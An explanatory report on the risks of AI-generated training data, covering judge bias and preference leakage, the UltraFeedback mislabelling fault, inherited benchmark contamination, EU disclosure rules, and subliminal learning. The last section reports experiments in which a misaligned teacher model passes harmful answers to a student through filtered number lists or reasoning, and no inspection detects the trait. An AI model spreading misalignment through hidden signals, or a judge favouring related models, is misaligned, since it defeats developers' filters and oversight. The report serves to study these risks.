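# Risks of AI-generated training data: hidden errors, amplified artifacts and feedback between generators and judges

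## How language models come to write, select and grade training data

Developers train a large language model by showing it many examples of text and adjusting its weights, the numbers inside it, until text like those examples becomes more probable. People wrote nearly all the examples for the first chatbots and ranked the chatbots' answers. Language models now do much of this writing and ranking. In *Lecture 7* of his course on post-training (the stage that turns a general text predictor into an assistant), Lambert defines synthetic data as any training data that another AI model generated at least in part. The definition covers textbook passages, worked solutions, and verdicts on which of two answers is better.

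Using language models to write, select and grade training data is cheap and often works. But a mistake can enter a training set without any sign of where it came from, small quirks in one model's output can spread to its successors, and a model used for grading may score text like its own too highly.

This report refers to three roles. The generator writes training examples or test questions, the judge scores or compares outputs, and the learner is the model that developers train on the resulting data. A single model can fill all three roles.

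### An invented example

Suppose a company wants a small model that answers questions about household repairs. It collects 1,000 prompts, such as how to stop a tap dripping, and has a generator write four answers to each. A judge picks the best answer to each prompt, and the company trains its learner on the 1,000 winners. It then takes 200 new prompts, each with an existing reference answer, and has a judge pick the better of the learner's answer and the reference. The judge picks the learner's answer 130 times, and the company reports a win rate of 65%.

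Nobody at the company has read any of the answers. The 65% may be accurate, or it may partly reflect a bias toward numbered lists that the generator and judge share and the learner has picked up. Which is true depends partly on how the data affected the learner.

### How a learner takes in the data

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) treats each kept answer as something to imitate. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, compared human and generated training data at equal cost, and they give the standard objective:

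$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the kept answer, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the learner, with weights $\theta$, assigns to that answer. Training raises that probability, but the formula has no term for why the judge chose the answer. If the winning answer about the tap gives sound steps, opens with a compliment and gets the washer size wrong, training makes all three more likely.

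Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) works on pairs: a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. The repair company could use the best and worst of each four. The objective is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\beta\Delta)\big], \qquad \Delta = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

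where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the learner from before this stage, $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the learner may drift from the copy. At the start learner and copy are identical, so $\Delta = 0$ and the loss is about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, $\Delta$ becomes $\log 4$, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls to about 0.63. Features that both answers share give this objective little to work on. It acts on the contrast between them, and the judge decided which side of the contrast counts as better. DPO therefore carries a judge's taste more directly than SFT does.

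In reinforcement learning (RL), the model being trained writes the answers it learns from. Each answer gets a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward answers more probable. For mathematics or code, a program can compute the reward by checking the result. Answers to open-ended requests need a model to grade them, often with a rubric, which is a list of criteria for the prompt. In a baseline run from *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge model with 8 billion parameters decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is computed from these weighted yes-or-no decisions.

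Distillation means that a student model copies a teacher. Lambert separates two uses of the word. In the technical sense, the student matches the teacher's whole probability distribution over the next token (a word or piece of a word). In everyday use, it simply trains on text that a stronger model wrote. The two are close relatives: as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, point out, the technical loss reduces to ordinary SFT when developers have only the teacher's text. In on-policy distillation the student writes and the teacher marks every token. For a token $w$ that follows the text $h$, the mark is

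$$\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{teacher}}(w \mid h)}{\pi_\theta(w \mid h)}$$

which is positive where the teacher gives the token a higher probability than the student $\pi_\theta$ does. The teacher there does a judge's work, token by token.

The preferred methods change quickly. Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers* traces them from 2022 to 2026. InstructGPT, in 2022, used SFT on human demonstrations and then RL against a reward model built from human comparisons. In the 2026 recipes, several laboratories each train specialist models and distil them into one. DPO has dropped out of most leading recipes but remains common in open research.

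### Scores and win rates

A judge can grade answers in two ways. A pointwise score rates one answer on its own, such as 7 out of 10 or the share of rubric criteria met. A pairwise comparison compares two answers, and the win rate is the share of comparisons that the model under test wins. A win rate is meaningful only relative to the opponent. On plumbing questions, for example, a 65% win rate against hasty forum replies is a smaller achievement than a 65% win rate against a plumber's answers.

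The order of the two answers can also affect a judge's verdict, so careful researchers shuffle it. Banerjee and colleagues had their labelling judge vote 32 times on every training pair, with the answers in random order, and kept the majority verdict. They then tested each trained model on 2,048 unseen prompts, comparing its answer to each prompt with a reference answer.

### One judge, three jobs

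In the repair company's pipeline, a judge can filter or label data before training and measure the finished model afterward. With RL, it could also supply the reward during training. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) makes a similar distinction between "annotator-oriented" uses, which produce labels, and "evaluator-oriented" uses, which measure. The distinction matters because filtering and rewarding change the model being trained, while measuring should not.

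Some researchers use different models for different jobs. Banerjee and colleagues used a Llama-based generator, a Qwen model to label the pairs and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to measure the results. The rubric experiment with the 8-billion-parameter judge used GPT-4o for the final grades.

Other papers use or propose one model for more than one of these jobs. In *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026), the same version of GPT-4o supplies the reward for factual questions and then grades the learner on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The judge compares each answer with a known correct one, which leaves less room for its own preferences, and a Gemini model grades a second benchmark. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), about a simulator for dental hygiene coaching, proposes that a single judge review both the training data and the models built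 from it, because faculty cannot read everything. The judge would first have to pass checks for consistency and family bias.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese open-weight model, describes the most complete merger of generator and judge. For tasks that no program can check, the model being trained serves as its own reward model, and its developers train it to write and judge together. They report robust scoring from a small set of human annotations.

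*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) calls an evaluation "a circular test" when the final judge is the one that gave the reward, or a model from its family. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), a paper on automated report grading, notes that such overlap can happen by accident, when two stages of a pipeline share an underlying model or a similar prompt.

### Four arrows of influence

Drawn as a diagram, the pipeline has four arrows.

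- Generator to learner: the learner imitates the generator's facts, mistakes, phrasing and layout.
- Judge to learner: by keeping, ranking or rewarding answers, the judge decides which of those features the learner meets most often.
- Learner to generator: the trained model can write the next round of data, a loop that van Duijn and colleagues place at the centre of their account of synthetic data. The repair company closes it if its learner answers the next 1,000 prompts. In RL it is closed from the start.
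- Judge to reported score: the verdicts become the number that the company publishes.

A judge model can both select a learner's training data and score the trained learner. If the same model or two closely related models do both jobs, the published score partly measures how well training has fitted the learner to its grader. One form of this is preference leakage, in which a judge gives inflated scores to a learner whose training data came from a model related to the judge. When the learner is then used to generate new training data, effects can repeat from round to round. The best-known danger of this loop is model collapse, in which models retrained on their own output lose rare content.

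### Why developers do it anyway

Cost is the most obvious reason to have language models write and grade training data. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that a human preference pair costs about $1.30 in labour alone, based on the low end of what an earlier crowdwork project paid. Their synthetic pairs cost about 1 cent each for helpfulness and 2 cents for summarization, including generation and labelling. Lambert roughly estimates that a human preference costs from $1 to more than $10, while a model's costs less than a cent.

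In the same experiments, $200 to $400 of synthetic data was enough for high win rates. Human data needed $13,000 to compete, and even then it beat the best synthetic result for only two of three models on helpfulness and for none on summarization. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, peaked at a summarization win rate of 0.72 with synthetic data and 0.59 with human data. Win rates from synthetic data levelled off well before $1,000, however. The researchers suspect that one small generator and one labelling judge had little new to add.

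Those win rates come from a model judge of a different family from both the generator and the labelling judge. This is a useful safeguard, but it would not detect a bias towards machine-like prose that all three models shared.

Tests with fixed answers avoid that problem and also show gains. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a report on a 550-billion-parameter model, describes several trials on smaller or intermediate models. Adding legal datasets, most of them written or rewritten by a language model, raised average accuracy on the LegalBench tasks from 64.6 to 74.7. Synthetic questions modelled on public benchmarks raised scores on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, from 30.8 to 41.9, but average mathematics scores only from 87.6 to 87.9. NVIDIA seeded those questions from the benchmarks' training portions, not their test portions, so some of the gain may reflect practice with the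 format.

Developers also use generated text because the supply of human text is limited. Van Duijn and colleagues reproduce a projection that developers will exhaust the stock of public human text around 2028. Models can also generate text on subjects where human text is scarce. In *QVAC Genesis III*, Vitabile, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) used one 32-billion-parameter model to write both the questions and the explanations in a science and mathematics corpus of 191 billion tokens. Small models trained on it beat models trained on Cosmopedia, an older open corpus. Cosmopedia is itself synthetic, so the result shows that generated corpora differ in quality, but not how either compares with good human text.

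Developers differ in how much they rely on model-generated training data. *The Messy Reality of Scale* (Abdin and McHardy, 2026) puts the synthetic share of pre-training data at 13% for Laguna XS.2, a coding model from the company poolside. Microsoft AI (2026) trained MAI-Thinking-1 without distilling from third-party models, although according to Interconnects it did distil its own specialist models into the final one. Lambert reports that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

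Model judges have spread even faster in research. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,334 papers on text generation from four conferences. Before 2023, fewer than 1% used a model judge. In 2025, 46% did, while 43% used human evaluation, and only 16% of that year's papers checked the judge against human judgments. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) surveyed 67 papers on measuring models' uncertainty and found such a check in 14 of the 61 that used any automated judge.

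### What a neutral instrument would be

A thermometer that reads two degrees high is still good for telling which of two rooms is warmer. Researchers who report a win rate without further checks rely on the judge in much the same way. Write the judge's score for an answer as $s = q + e$, where $q$ is the answer's real quality and $e$ the judge's error. The judge is a neutral instrument if

$$\mathbb{E}[e \mid \text{author}, \text{training history}] = c$$

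that is, if the average error is the same constant whoever wrote the text and however developers trained the learner. A neutral judge may be harsh, since $c$ cancels when one compares two models. It may be noisy, since noise shrinks as comparisons accumulate. With 2,048 comparisons, chance alone moves a win rate near 50% by about 1.1 percentage points (one standard error). But a judge that tilts five points towards the learner still tilts five points after a million comparisons. Lambert passes on a rule of thumb from early debates over AI feedback that fits here: human preference data is noisy with little bias, synthetic preference data the reverse.

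*Context Over Content* (2026) describes as "largely unverified" the common assumption that judges respond only to a text's meaning and not to the context around it. Even if the assumption held, a judge could still reward an author's habits, because they appear in the text itself, without any hint of who wrote it.

*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of work on how AI search tools choose and cite sources, accepts a judge "as a measured instrument, not as an unexamined source of truth". Judges are usually measured by how often they agree with people. In the study by Banerjee and colleagues, the judge used for measurement agreed with two human annotators on 72% and 76% of 50 helpfulness comparisons, while the annotators agreed with each other on 80%, so by this standard the judge is nearly as good as a person.

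A judge's agreement rate doesn't measure whether its errors favour one side. If the learner should win 50 of 100 comparisons against the reference and the judge gets 24 wrong, the judge agrees with the truth 76% of the time. The reported win rate is 50% if the errors are split evenly between the two sides, but 74% if they all favour the learner.

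## Where errors enter generated data and why their source is hard to find

An answer about a dripping tap passes through a prompt list, a template, a generator, some parsing code and a judge before the repair company's learner trains on it. Any of these can introduce an error, and the training file usually keeps only the finished text. A wrong washer size that the generator produced therefore looks the same as one caused by a bug in the company's code, though the two need different fixes.

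### From the seed prompt to the merged file

A pipeline starts with seed prompts, the questions or topics that developers give the generator. If the seeds include no questions about gas boilers, the learner gets no training on them. Seeds can also be badly written. *When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) audited five open datasets of preference pairs using a model judge, which rated 35% of the prompts in one of them, HelpSteer, as average or worse. Those prompts lacked context or left the user's intent unclear. A seed can also be a question from a public test, which makes that test unreliable for every model trained on the data.

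The generator, or teacher, then adds factual errors of its own. *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025) contains one of the few direct counts of these errors. A model judge checked 40 randomly chosen synthetic training answers against external sources and found clear factual errors in 11 (27.5%). Less certain errors, such as a wrong accreditation body or an invented score cutoff, brought the total to 16. The sample is small (the 95% interval for the stricter count runs from 16% to 43%) and no person checked the judge's verdicts, so the true rate could be much higher or lower.

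Prompt templates are the fixed wording that developers wrap around every seed. If the repair company's template asks for five numbered steps, every answer has five steps, even when the question needs only one sentence. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) cites earlier work by Chen and colleagues in which the uniform format of synthetic data led models to overfit to the pattern and follow instructions less well. An easy test is to reword the template and run it again. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026) treats errors that shift with the prompt's wording as a sign that a system is responding to surface form.

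Parsing code turns a model's free text into a field a program can use. If a judge writes "3 out of 10 overall, though 9 for tone" and the code keeps the last number, the file records a 9 instead of a 3. In *Where can I find wildchat-50m judgement data documentation?*, a Hugging Face forum thread, a user noticed that the judge behind a public dataset of verdicts sometimes gave a grade that wasn't a number, and asked how the dataset's makers had parsed it. The answer was that there seemed to be no documentation beyond the paper and the code.

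Automatic labels are judgments, such as which of two answers is better or whether a sentence is toxic. Djuhera and colleagues checked the labels in their five datasets with an independent reward model, a model trained to score answers. In four of the five, it agreed with only 70–80% of the recorded preferences. Agreement was higher for the fifth, which consists entirely of code, perhaps because a syntax error or a missing feature is easy to spot.

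A filter removes only the errors it can recognise. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), one model produced both the training rows and the test items, then screened them in a second pass. The paper notes that accuracy in its experiments therefore means agreement with that model. If the repair company's generator has wrongly learned that one washer size fits every tap, a filter built on the same model will probably let the claim through, and a test written by that model will mark it correct.

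Filters that use only one signal also miss a lot. Djuhera and colleagues found that neither prompt quality nor reward score was enough by itself. They combined several signals to select a mixture from all five datasets. The mixture was 30% smaller than the best single dataset, and models trained on it did better on key benchmarks.

In the last step, developers merge several datasets into one, which brings in duplicates and test questions. Merging can also destroy evidence. If one source has scores out of 10 with written reasons and another has only "chosen" and "rejected" labels, the simplest common format is the chosen-rejected pair, and the reasons are lost.

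### Why averaging does not remove these errors

Human annotators also make many mistakes, but extra labels can correct much of their error. *Do It Right!* distinguishes random errors, which differ from one another and have no single root cause, from systematic errors, which share a cause. An annotator who clicks the wrong button makes a random error, and a colleague who labels the same item will probably not repeat it.

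Collecting more labels per item averages out random errors but not systematic ones. If five annotators are each wrong on 20% of yes-or-no items, independently, their majority vote is wrong on about 5.8%. If a model gets the same 20% wrong every time, the majority of five votes from it is still wrong on 20%. Similarly, Banerjee and colleagues' use of 32 votes per pair handles the effect of answer order well, because that effect changes from vote to vote, but it cannot remove a bias that affects all 32.

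A learner also averages over many similar examples. If half the labels in a ten-class task are wrong and the errors are spread evenly over the other nine classes, the true label still has 50% of the examples and each wrong one has under 6%, so a learner with enough data can recover the right answer. If the labeller instead always mistakes five of the classes for a neighbouring class, the error rate is the same, but the learner will learn those five classes wrongly however much data it gets.

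Labels from real models lie between these extremes. *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025) used Llama-3-70B to label SemEval, a dataset about semantic relations, and compared the mistakes with artificial noise. Both kinds of label were wrong about half the time. The artificial noise had roughly the same error rate in each class, while Llama's accuracy varied much more from class to class and its mistakes depended on how the classes were related.

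*Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) reports that small classifiers trained on model-written labels did worse on every dataset than those trained on gold labels. They failed most on rare classes and stopped improving earlier as the data grew. The paper attributes this earlier plateau to systematic errors in the labels. The experiments used at most 5,000 training examples, so the plateau was observed only on fairly small datasets.

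Generated errors are also fluent. A careless human answer often has a visible flaw, such as a typo or a missing step, but a generator states the wrong washer size as fluently as the right one. If it writes four answers to the prompt, all four may contain the same mistake, and anyone who treats agreement as a sign of truth will then be more confident in the error. *Do It Right!* puts hallucinations in their own category because the model produces them independently of the source text.

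Human annotators also share misconceptions, and *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* points out that their errors depend on the item, unlike the artificial noise in many experiments. But a crowd of annotators has more varied habits than a single generator. The generator's uniformity helps once the cause of an error is found. According to *Do It Right!*, systematic errors are the most productive to work on because a single fix resolves many failures at once.

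### The UltraFeedback fault

UltraFeedback is an open dataset of about 64,000 prompts, each with four answers from different models. GPT-4 rated every answer for helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. The dataset also includes a written critique and an overall score for each answer. To make pairs for DPO, developers labelled the answer with the highest overall score "chosen" and a random one of the other three "rejected" (*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, 2025). *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) reports that the resulting training set has 61,100 pairs. Hugging Face's H4 team used it to train Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open chatbot.

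Some of the worst answers had an overall score of 10, the maximum. Suppose four answers deserve 8, 7, 5 and 1, but the file records the 1 as a 10. The rule then selects the worst answer as "chosen". Any answer randomly drawn as "rejected" is better, so DPO trains the learner towards the worst of the four.

Picking the highest-scored answer for each prompt also makes errors more frequent in the pairs than in the answers. The first count found about 2,000 problem cases. If each was a single answer, they make up 0.8% of the roughly 256,000 answers. But an answer wrongly scored 10 is nearly always picked from its group of four, so 2,000 of them in separate prompts would reverse about 3% of the pairs.

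Argilla, a company that makes data-annotation tools, found the problem in late 2023 when its staff sorted the chosen answers by score, read through the top of the list and noticed that many were bad. They then compared the scores with GPT-4's critiques and found highly negative comments on answers scored 10. After identifying hundreds of such cases, they reported the bug to the dataset's makers and the H4 team, and soon narrowed the problem to about 2,000 examples.

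Argilla's account describes the mismatch but doesn't identify its cause. Parsing code that misread low scores could have produced it, as could a judge that wrote a harsh critique and then gave a 10. GPT-4's raw replies would distinguish the two.

While the original data was being repaired, Argilla dropped the overall score and ranked the answers by the average of the four separate ratings. This changed the chosen answer in about half of cases. Argilla then trained a new model, Notus 7B, using Zephyr's recipe and changing only the preference data. On the two chat benchmarks Argilla reported, Notus had a win rate of 91.42% on AlpacaEval, against Zephyr's 90.60%, and scored 7.30 out of 10 on MT-Bench, against Zephyr's 7.34. Its average over seven academic tests was 52.89, against 52.15 for Zephyr.

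These differences are small, and they don't measure the effect of the fault, because false 10s can explain only a few percent of the changed pairs. Most of the changes must come from the new scoring rule. It is more worrying that Zephyr scored about as well as its corrected version, because nobody would have guessed from its benchmark results that some of its training pairs were backwards.

Correcting the false 10s does not settle what the right label would be. In *Helpful or Safe?*, three independent scorers re-scored 500 random UltraFeedback pairs. Two general-purpose reward models matched the recorded preference in 73.0% and 74.6% of cases, while a scorer trained for safety matched it in 45.2%, below the 50% expected by chance. According to the paper, this happens because combining four ratings into one verdict forces a choice between helpfulness and safety, and the labels record one such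 choice. Some of the disagreement that Djuhera and colleagues measured may therefore reflect different values, and some may be the reward model's own error.

### Errors inherited from older datasets

Most developers build new datasets from existing ones by rewriting the questions, having a stronger model answer them again, or combining several collections. Errors in the original datasets can therefore carry over into the new ones. *Tracing the Roots* (Li, Shang and colleagues, April 2026) mapped the data lineage of datasets used in post-training, meaning which earlier datasets each was built from.

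The search began with 83 popular text datasets on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models and data. For each dataset, language-model agents read its description page and followed its links to papers, code repositories and blog posts. Other agents listed the datasets used to make it, leaving out those mentioned only as benchmarks or comparisons. For each link between datasets, they recorded the type of derivation, a confidence level and the supporting evidence. Another agent then merged duplicate names and deleted impossible links, such as those from a source newer than the dataset supposedly made from it. The agents repeated this procedure for every source until they reached datasets that had no identifiable ancestors or dated from before 2020. The resulting graph had 430 datasets and 971 links.

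By one measure, mathematics data has the deepest ancestry, averaging 2.92 generations compared with 1.05 for general-purpose data. A mistake in a widely reused dataset can spread to many others. NuminaMath-CoT, a collection of worked solutions, feeds directly into 13 other datasets in the graph. The number of new general-purpose datasets without an identifiable ancestor also fell, from 41 in 2024 to 5 in 2025.

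The graph showed much accidental duplication. In open-instruct-v1, 46.48% of the data was redundant, counting only exact matches of instruction, input and output. Its makers had included the self_instruct dataset directly and again through Alpaca, which derives from it. Of the 83 starting datasets, 17 had redundancy above 1%. In SFT, an example that appears twice has twice the weight, and so does any error in it.

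Test questions enter training data in the same ways. Li and colleagues report contamination, meaning benchmark questions inside training data, in 19 datasets and across five benchmarks. Their table of measured leaks has 19 rows but only 15 distinct datasets, because some datasets contain questions from more than one benchmark. The clearest case of inherited contamination is Caco-1.3M, a mathematics dataset that contains 1,672 (37.95%) of the 4,406 olympiad problems in the Omni-MATH benchmark. Its makers did not add Omni-MATH themselves. The problems came through two datasets they drew on, both of which had included Omni-MATH directly. DeepScaleR-Preview-Dataset contains 79.48% of the benchmark's problems, and Big-Math-RL-Verified contains 57.97%.

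Some routes are much longer. Questions from TheoremQA, a test of university-level theorems, passed through four intermediate datasets before reaching a dataset called ScaleDiff-Math. Someone who checked only ScaleDiff-Math's immediate parent, DeepMath-103K, would see no mention of TheoremQA.

How much could such a leak inflate a score? Let $a$ be the learner's true accuracy, $c$ the share of the test in its training data, and $m$ the share of leaked questions it has memorised, independently of whether it could have solved them. The reported accuracy is then

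$$a + c\,m\,(1-a)$$

If the learner's true accuracy were 40%, Caco's leak were 38% and the learner had memorised half of the leaked questions, it would score about 51%. The memorised share is invented, as Li and colleagues measured only whether the questions were present, not how they affected scores.

Test questions that leak into training data do not always give a model an obvious advantage. UltraFeedback contains 811 of the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and Argilla warned that its own TruthfulQA results were probably unreliable for this reason. Yet when Djuhera and colleagues trained the same Llama model on different datasets, UltraFeedback raised its TruthfulQA score from 46.84 to 50.26, while a dataset of only coding examples raised it to 56.15. UltraFeedback may have helped less because its pairs teach model-written answers rather than the test's answer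 key. Even so, nobody can tell how much of the 50.26 came from exposure to the test questions.

Leaks can also distort comparisons between datasets. *OpenDataArena* (2025), from the same Shanghai laboratory as the lineage study, ranks more than 120 training datasets by fine-tuning a standard model on each and testing it on 22 benchmarks. The benchmarks include Omni-MATH and version 5 of the programming test LiveCodeBench, and Li and colleagues found leaks of both. A dataset that contains the leaked questions could rank higher than it deserves.

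Language model agents running on GPT-5.1 and two Gemini 2.5 models did the tracing, so the graph itself is partly generated data. Li and colleagues required evidence for each link and sent low-confidence links to human reviewers, but incorrect links with high confidence would not have gone to a reviewer. They report no accuracy rate for the finished graph. Where a dataset's description was vague, the agent made its best guess about how the data had changed. The agents also could not find sources that a dataset's makers had left out of their documentation.

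The percentages for redundancy and contamination are more reliable than the links because they come from exact text matching. They are more likely to be too low than too high, since exact matching misses reworded test questions.

### What a provenance record would hold

Reconstructing origins afterwards is slow and incomplete, and for text collected from the web it may be impossible. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (2026) assumes in its formal model that nobody can be certain where an individual example came from, which makes synthetic examples difficult to filter out. The practical time to record provenance is when the pipeline produces the example. The repair company could store something like this beside its answer about the tap:

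| Field | Entry for one answer | Fault it helps to find |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Prompt 412, from a forum archive, version 2 | Leaked test questions, missing topics |
| Generator | Model name and version, sampling settings, date | False beliefs of one model |
| Template | Full text of template 3 | Forced layout or wording |
| Raw output | The generator's reply before any processing | Truncation and parsing faults |
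| Judge | Model, rubric, full critique, parsed score | Scores that contradict the critique |
| Filter | Rule and version, pass or fail, reason | Errors that the filter cannot recognise |
| Ancestry | Parent datasets, versions, type of change | Inherited errors, duplicates, test questions |

The company can use these fields to search for causes. Suppose a plumber reads a sample and finds 40 answers with the wrong washer size. If the 40 come from several generators but all used template 3, the company should check the template first. If they share only a generator, it should check how that generator answers questions about washers. Without the record, the company can still delete the 40 answers, but it has no quick way to find other errors with the same cause.

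UltraFeedback included critiques along with its scores, so an outsider could see that the two were inconsistent. If it had contained only pairs of answers labeled "chosen" and "rejected", a reader could still have noticed a bad answer marked "chosen" but would have had no critique or score to check the label against. Djuhera and colleagues found that some open preference datasets contain only such pairs, with no indication of how much better the chosen answer is.

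A complete record would not make the data correct, and it would trace an answer only as far as the generator. The company can record which model produced the answer, but not which documents that model learned about washers from. Inspecting the examples also has limits, because a student model can pick up some of its teacher's traits from data with no visible connection to them.

### What developers disclose and what EU rules require

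Most developers of leading models do not publish their preference pairs. Djuhera and colleagues give licensing restrictions and concerns about intellectual property as common reasons. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 95 publications on the origins of training data, reports that major developers also keep data sources and training processes secret for commercial reasons. A developer who trains a learner on the output of such a model therefore knows which model wrote the text, but not what that model learned from.

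The European Union's AI Act now requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, including providers of free and open-source models, to publish a summary of the model's training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the form of the summary. It covers all stages of training, from pre-training to alignment and fine-tuning, and has a section on synthetic data.

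According to the notice, a provider that trained on synthetic data must name the general-purpose models that generated it, if those models are on the market. For any other model, including its own, the provider must give information that includes a general description of the model's training data, if known. This description is required only as far as people need it to exercise their legal rights or as needed to prevent evasion of the other disclosure duties. The Commission gives fair competition as one reason for this transparency, since disclosure can show when one company has distilled another's model.

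A public list of teachers would help trace errors by showing which models could have inherited a known flaw from the same generator. But the template does not require the exact mix of data sources, and it gives the size of the training data only in three very broad ranges for each type of content, with all sources combined. A reader could learn that a model was trained on another model's output, but not whether that output was 1% of the data or 60%. The notice's passage on synthetic data also mentions only models that generate data, not judges that select or rank it.

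The rules have been in force since August 2, 2025. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, its AI Office can enforce them from August 2, 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, and may leave gaps if they explain why the information is missing or too burdensome to recover.

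The Commission designed the summary mainly for copyright holders and others with legal rights in the data, and limited its detail to protect trade secrets. A provider could fill in every section correctly even if its preference data contained thousands of false 10s.

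## Traits that pass from model to model through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait of its teacher from text that has no apparent connection to the trait. A plumber can spot a wrong washer size in generated text, and a text search can find a leaked test question, but a trait can pass between models without leaving anything so visible in the data. Cloud, Le and colleagues first reported the effect in *Subliminal Learning* in July 2025, and *Nature* published the work in April 2026.

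### The owl experiment

Cloud and colleagues made the teacher by giving one of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before every conversation) saying that the model loved owls. They then asked the teacher to continue short lists of numbers. A program checked each reply against a strict format and discarded any that contained something other than numbers.

The student was the original model without the owl instruction. The researchers fine-tuned it on the remaining number lists, then asked it what its favourite animal was in many different wordings. They compared its answers with those of the original model and of a second student, trained on numbers the original model wrote without the owl instruction. The second comparison matters more because training on any number lists might change how a model talks about animals.

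After training on numbers written by a teacher model, student models named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release on the *Nature* paper. Students whose teacher had no favourite named that animal or tree 12% of the time. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code instead of numbers.

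The researchers then tried a misaligned teacher, one that gives harmful answers its developers would not want. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its lists. The student still began to give harmful answers. One of them, *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*, became the headline of a news report by Hughes.

In another version of the experiment, a misaligned teacher wrote out its reasoning on math problems, and a filter kept only reasoning that looked harmless and reached the right answer. The student trained on this reasoning became misaligned, while students of well-behaved teachers did not. This is closer to normal practice, since many developers train small models on the reasoning of larger ones.

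### The search for hidden owls

Cloud and colleagues checked whether the filter had missed hints of the trait. They asked language models to classify the data by trait, tried in-context learning (in which a model reads examples in its prompt instead of training on them), and read many examples themselves. None of these methods reliably revealed the trait.

Number lists from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano passed on its trait to a student based on the same model, but not to one based on Qwen2.5, a Chinese open-weight model. If the lists had contained hints about owls that any model could pick up, the Qwen student should have learned from them too. The pattern seems to affect only models built like the one that produced it.

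### Why imitation pulls a student towards its teacher

A theorem by Cloud and colleagues makes the result less strange. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights, and training then moves the teacher a short distance. If the student takes one small enough step towards imitating the teacher's outputs, on any inputs at all, that step does not move it away from the teacher. The reason fits in one line, using a first-order approximation from Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*:

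$$\Delta\theta_T^{\top} d \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\lVert J_x\,\Delta\theta_T\rVert^2\big] \;\ge\; 0$$

Here $\Delta\theta_T$ is the change in the teacher's weights from the starting point it shares with the student, $d$ is the direction of the student's first step, and $J_x$ measures how the outputs on input $x$ change with each weight. The left side is positive when the student's step points the same way as the teacher's change. The right side is an average of squares, so it cannot be negative.

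For example, a model might have only two weights, and training might raise the teacher's first weight by 1 and its second by 2. The student imitates an output equal to the first weight minus the second. Training lowered that output by 1 in the teacher, so the student lowers its first weight and raises its second, a step in the direction $(-1, +1)$. The first weight moves the wrong way, but the dot product of the step and the teacher's change is $-1 + 2 = 1$, so the step as a whole points towards the teacher. If the output had been twice the first weight minus the second, the teacher's training would not have changed it, and the student would have learned nothing.

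The guarantee covers only a single small step, and, as Madl notes, it establishes whether transfer can happen but not how much occurs. Moving towards the teacher's weights also does not ensure that the student acquires a particular trait. If the two models start from different weights, their outputs respond to those weights differently, so the right side is no longer a square and the guarantee no longer holds.

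Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated the effect in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) repeats the experiment with a network that has ten outputs for the digits and three spare ones with no task. The teacher trains on digit images. This training doesn't target the spare outputs directly, but it changes them because they share the network's earlier layers with the digit outputs.

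The student starts from the same initial weights as the teacher and learns only to match the three spare outputs, on 60,000 images of random noise. It never sees a digit, a label or the teacher's digit outputs. In Madl's experiment of this kind, the student still classified real digits with accuracy well above the 10% expected from guessing. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, trace the transfer to the layers that the spare and digit outputs share, because matching the spare outputs changes those layers in ways that also help with digits. In their experiments, transfer required the student and teacher to have the same starting weights.

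### An effect that depends on training details

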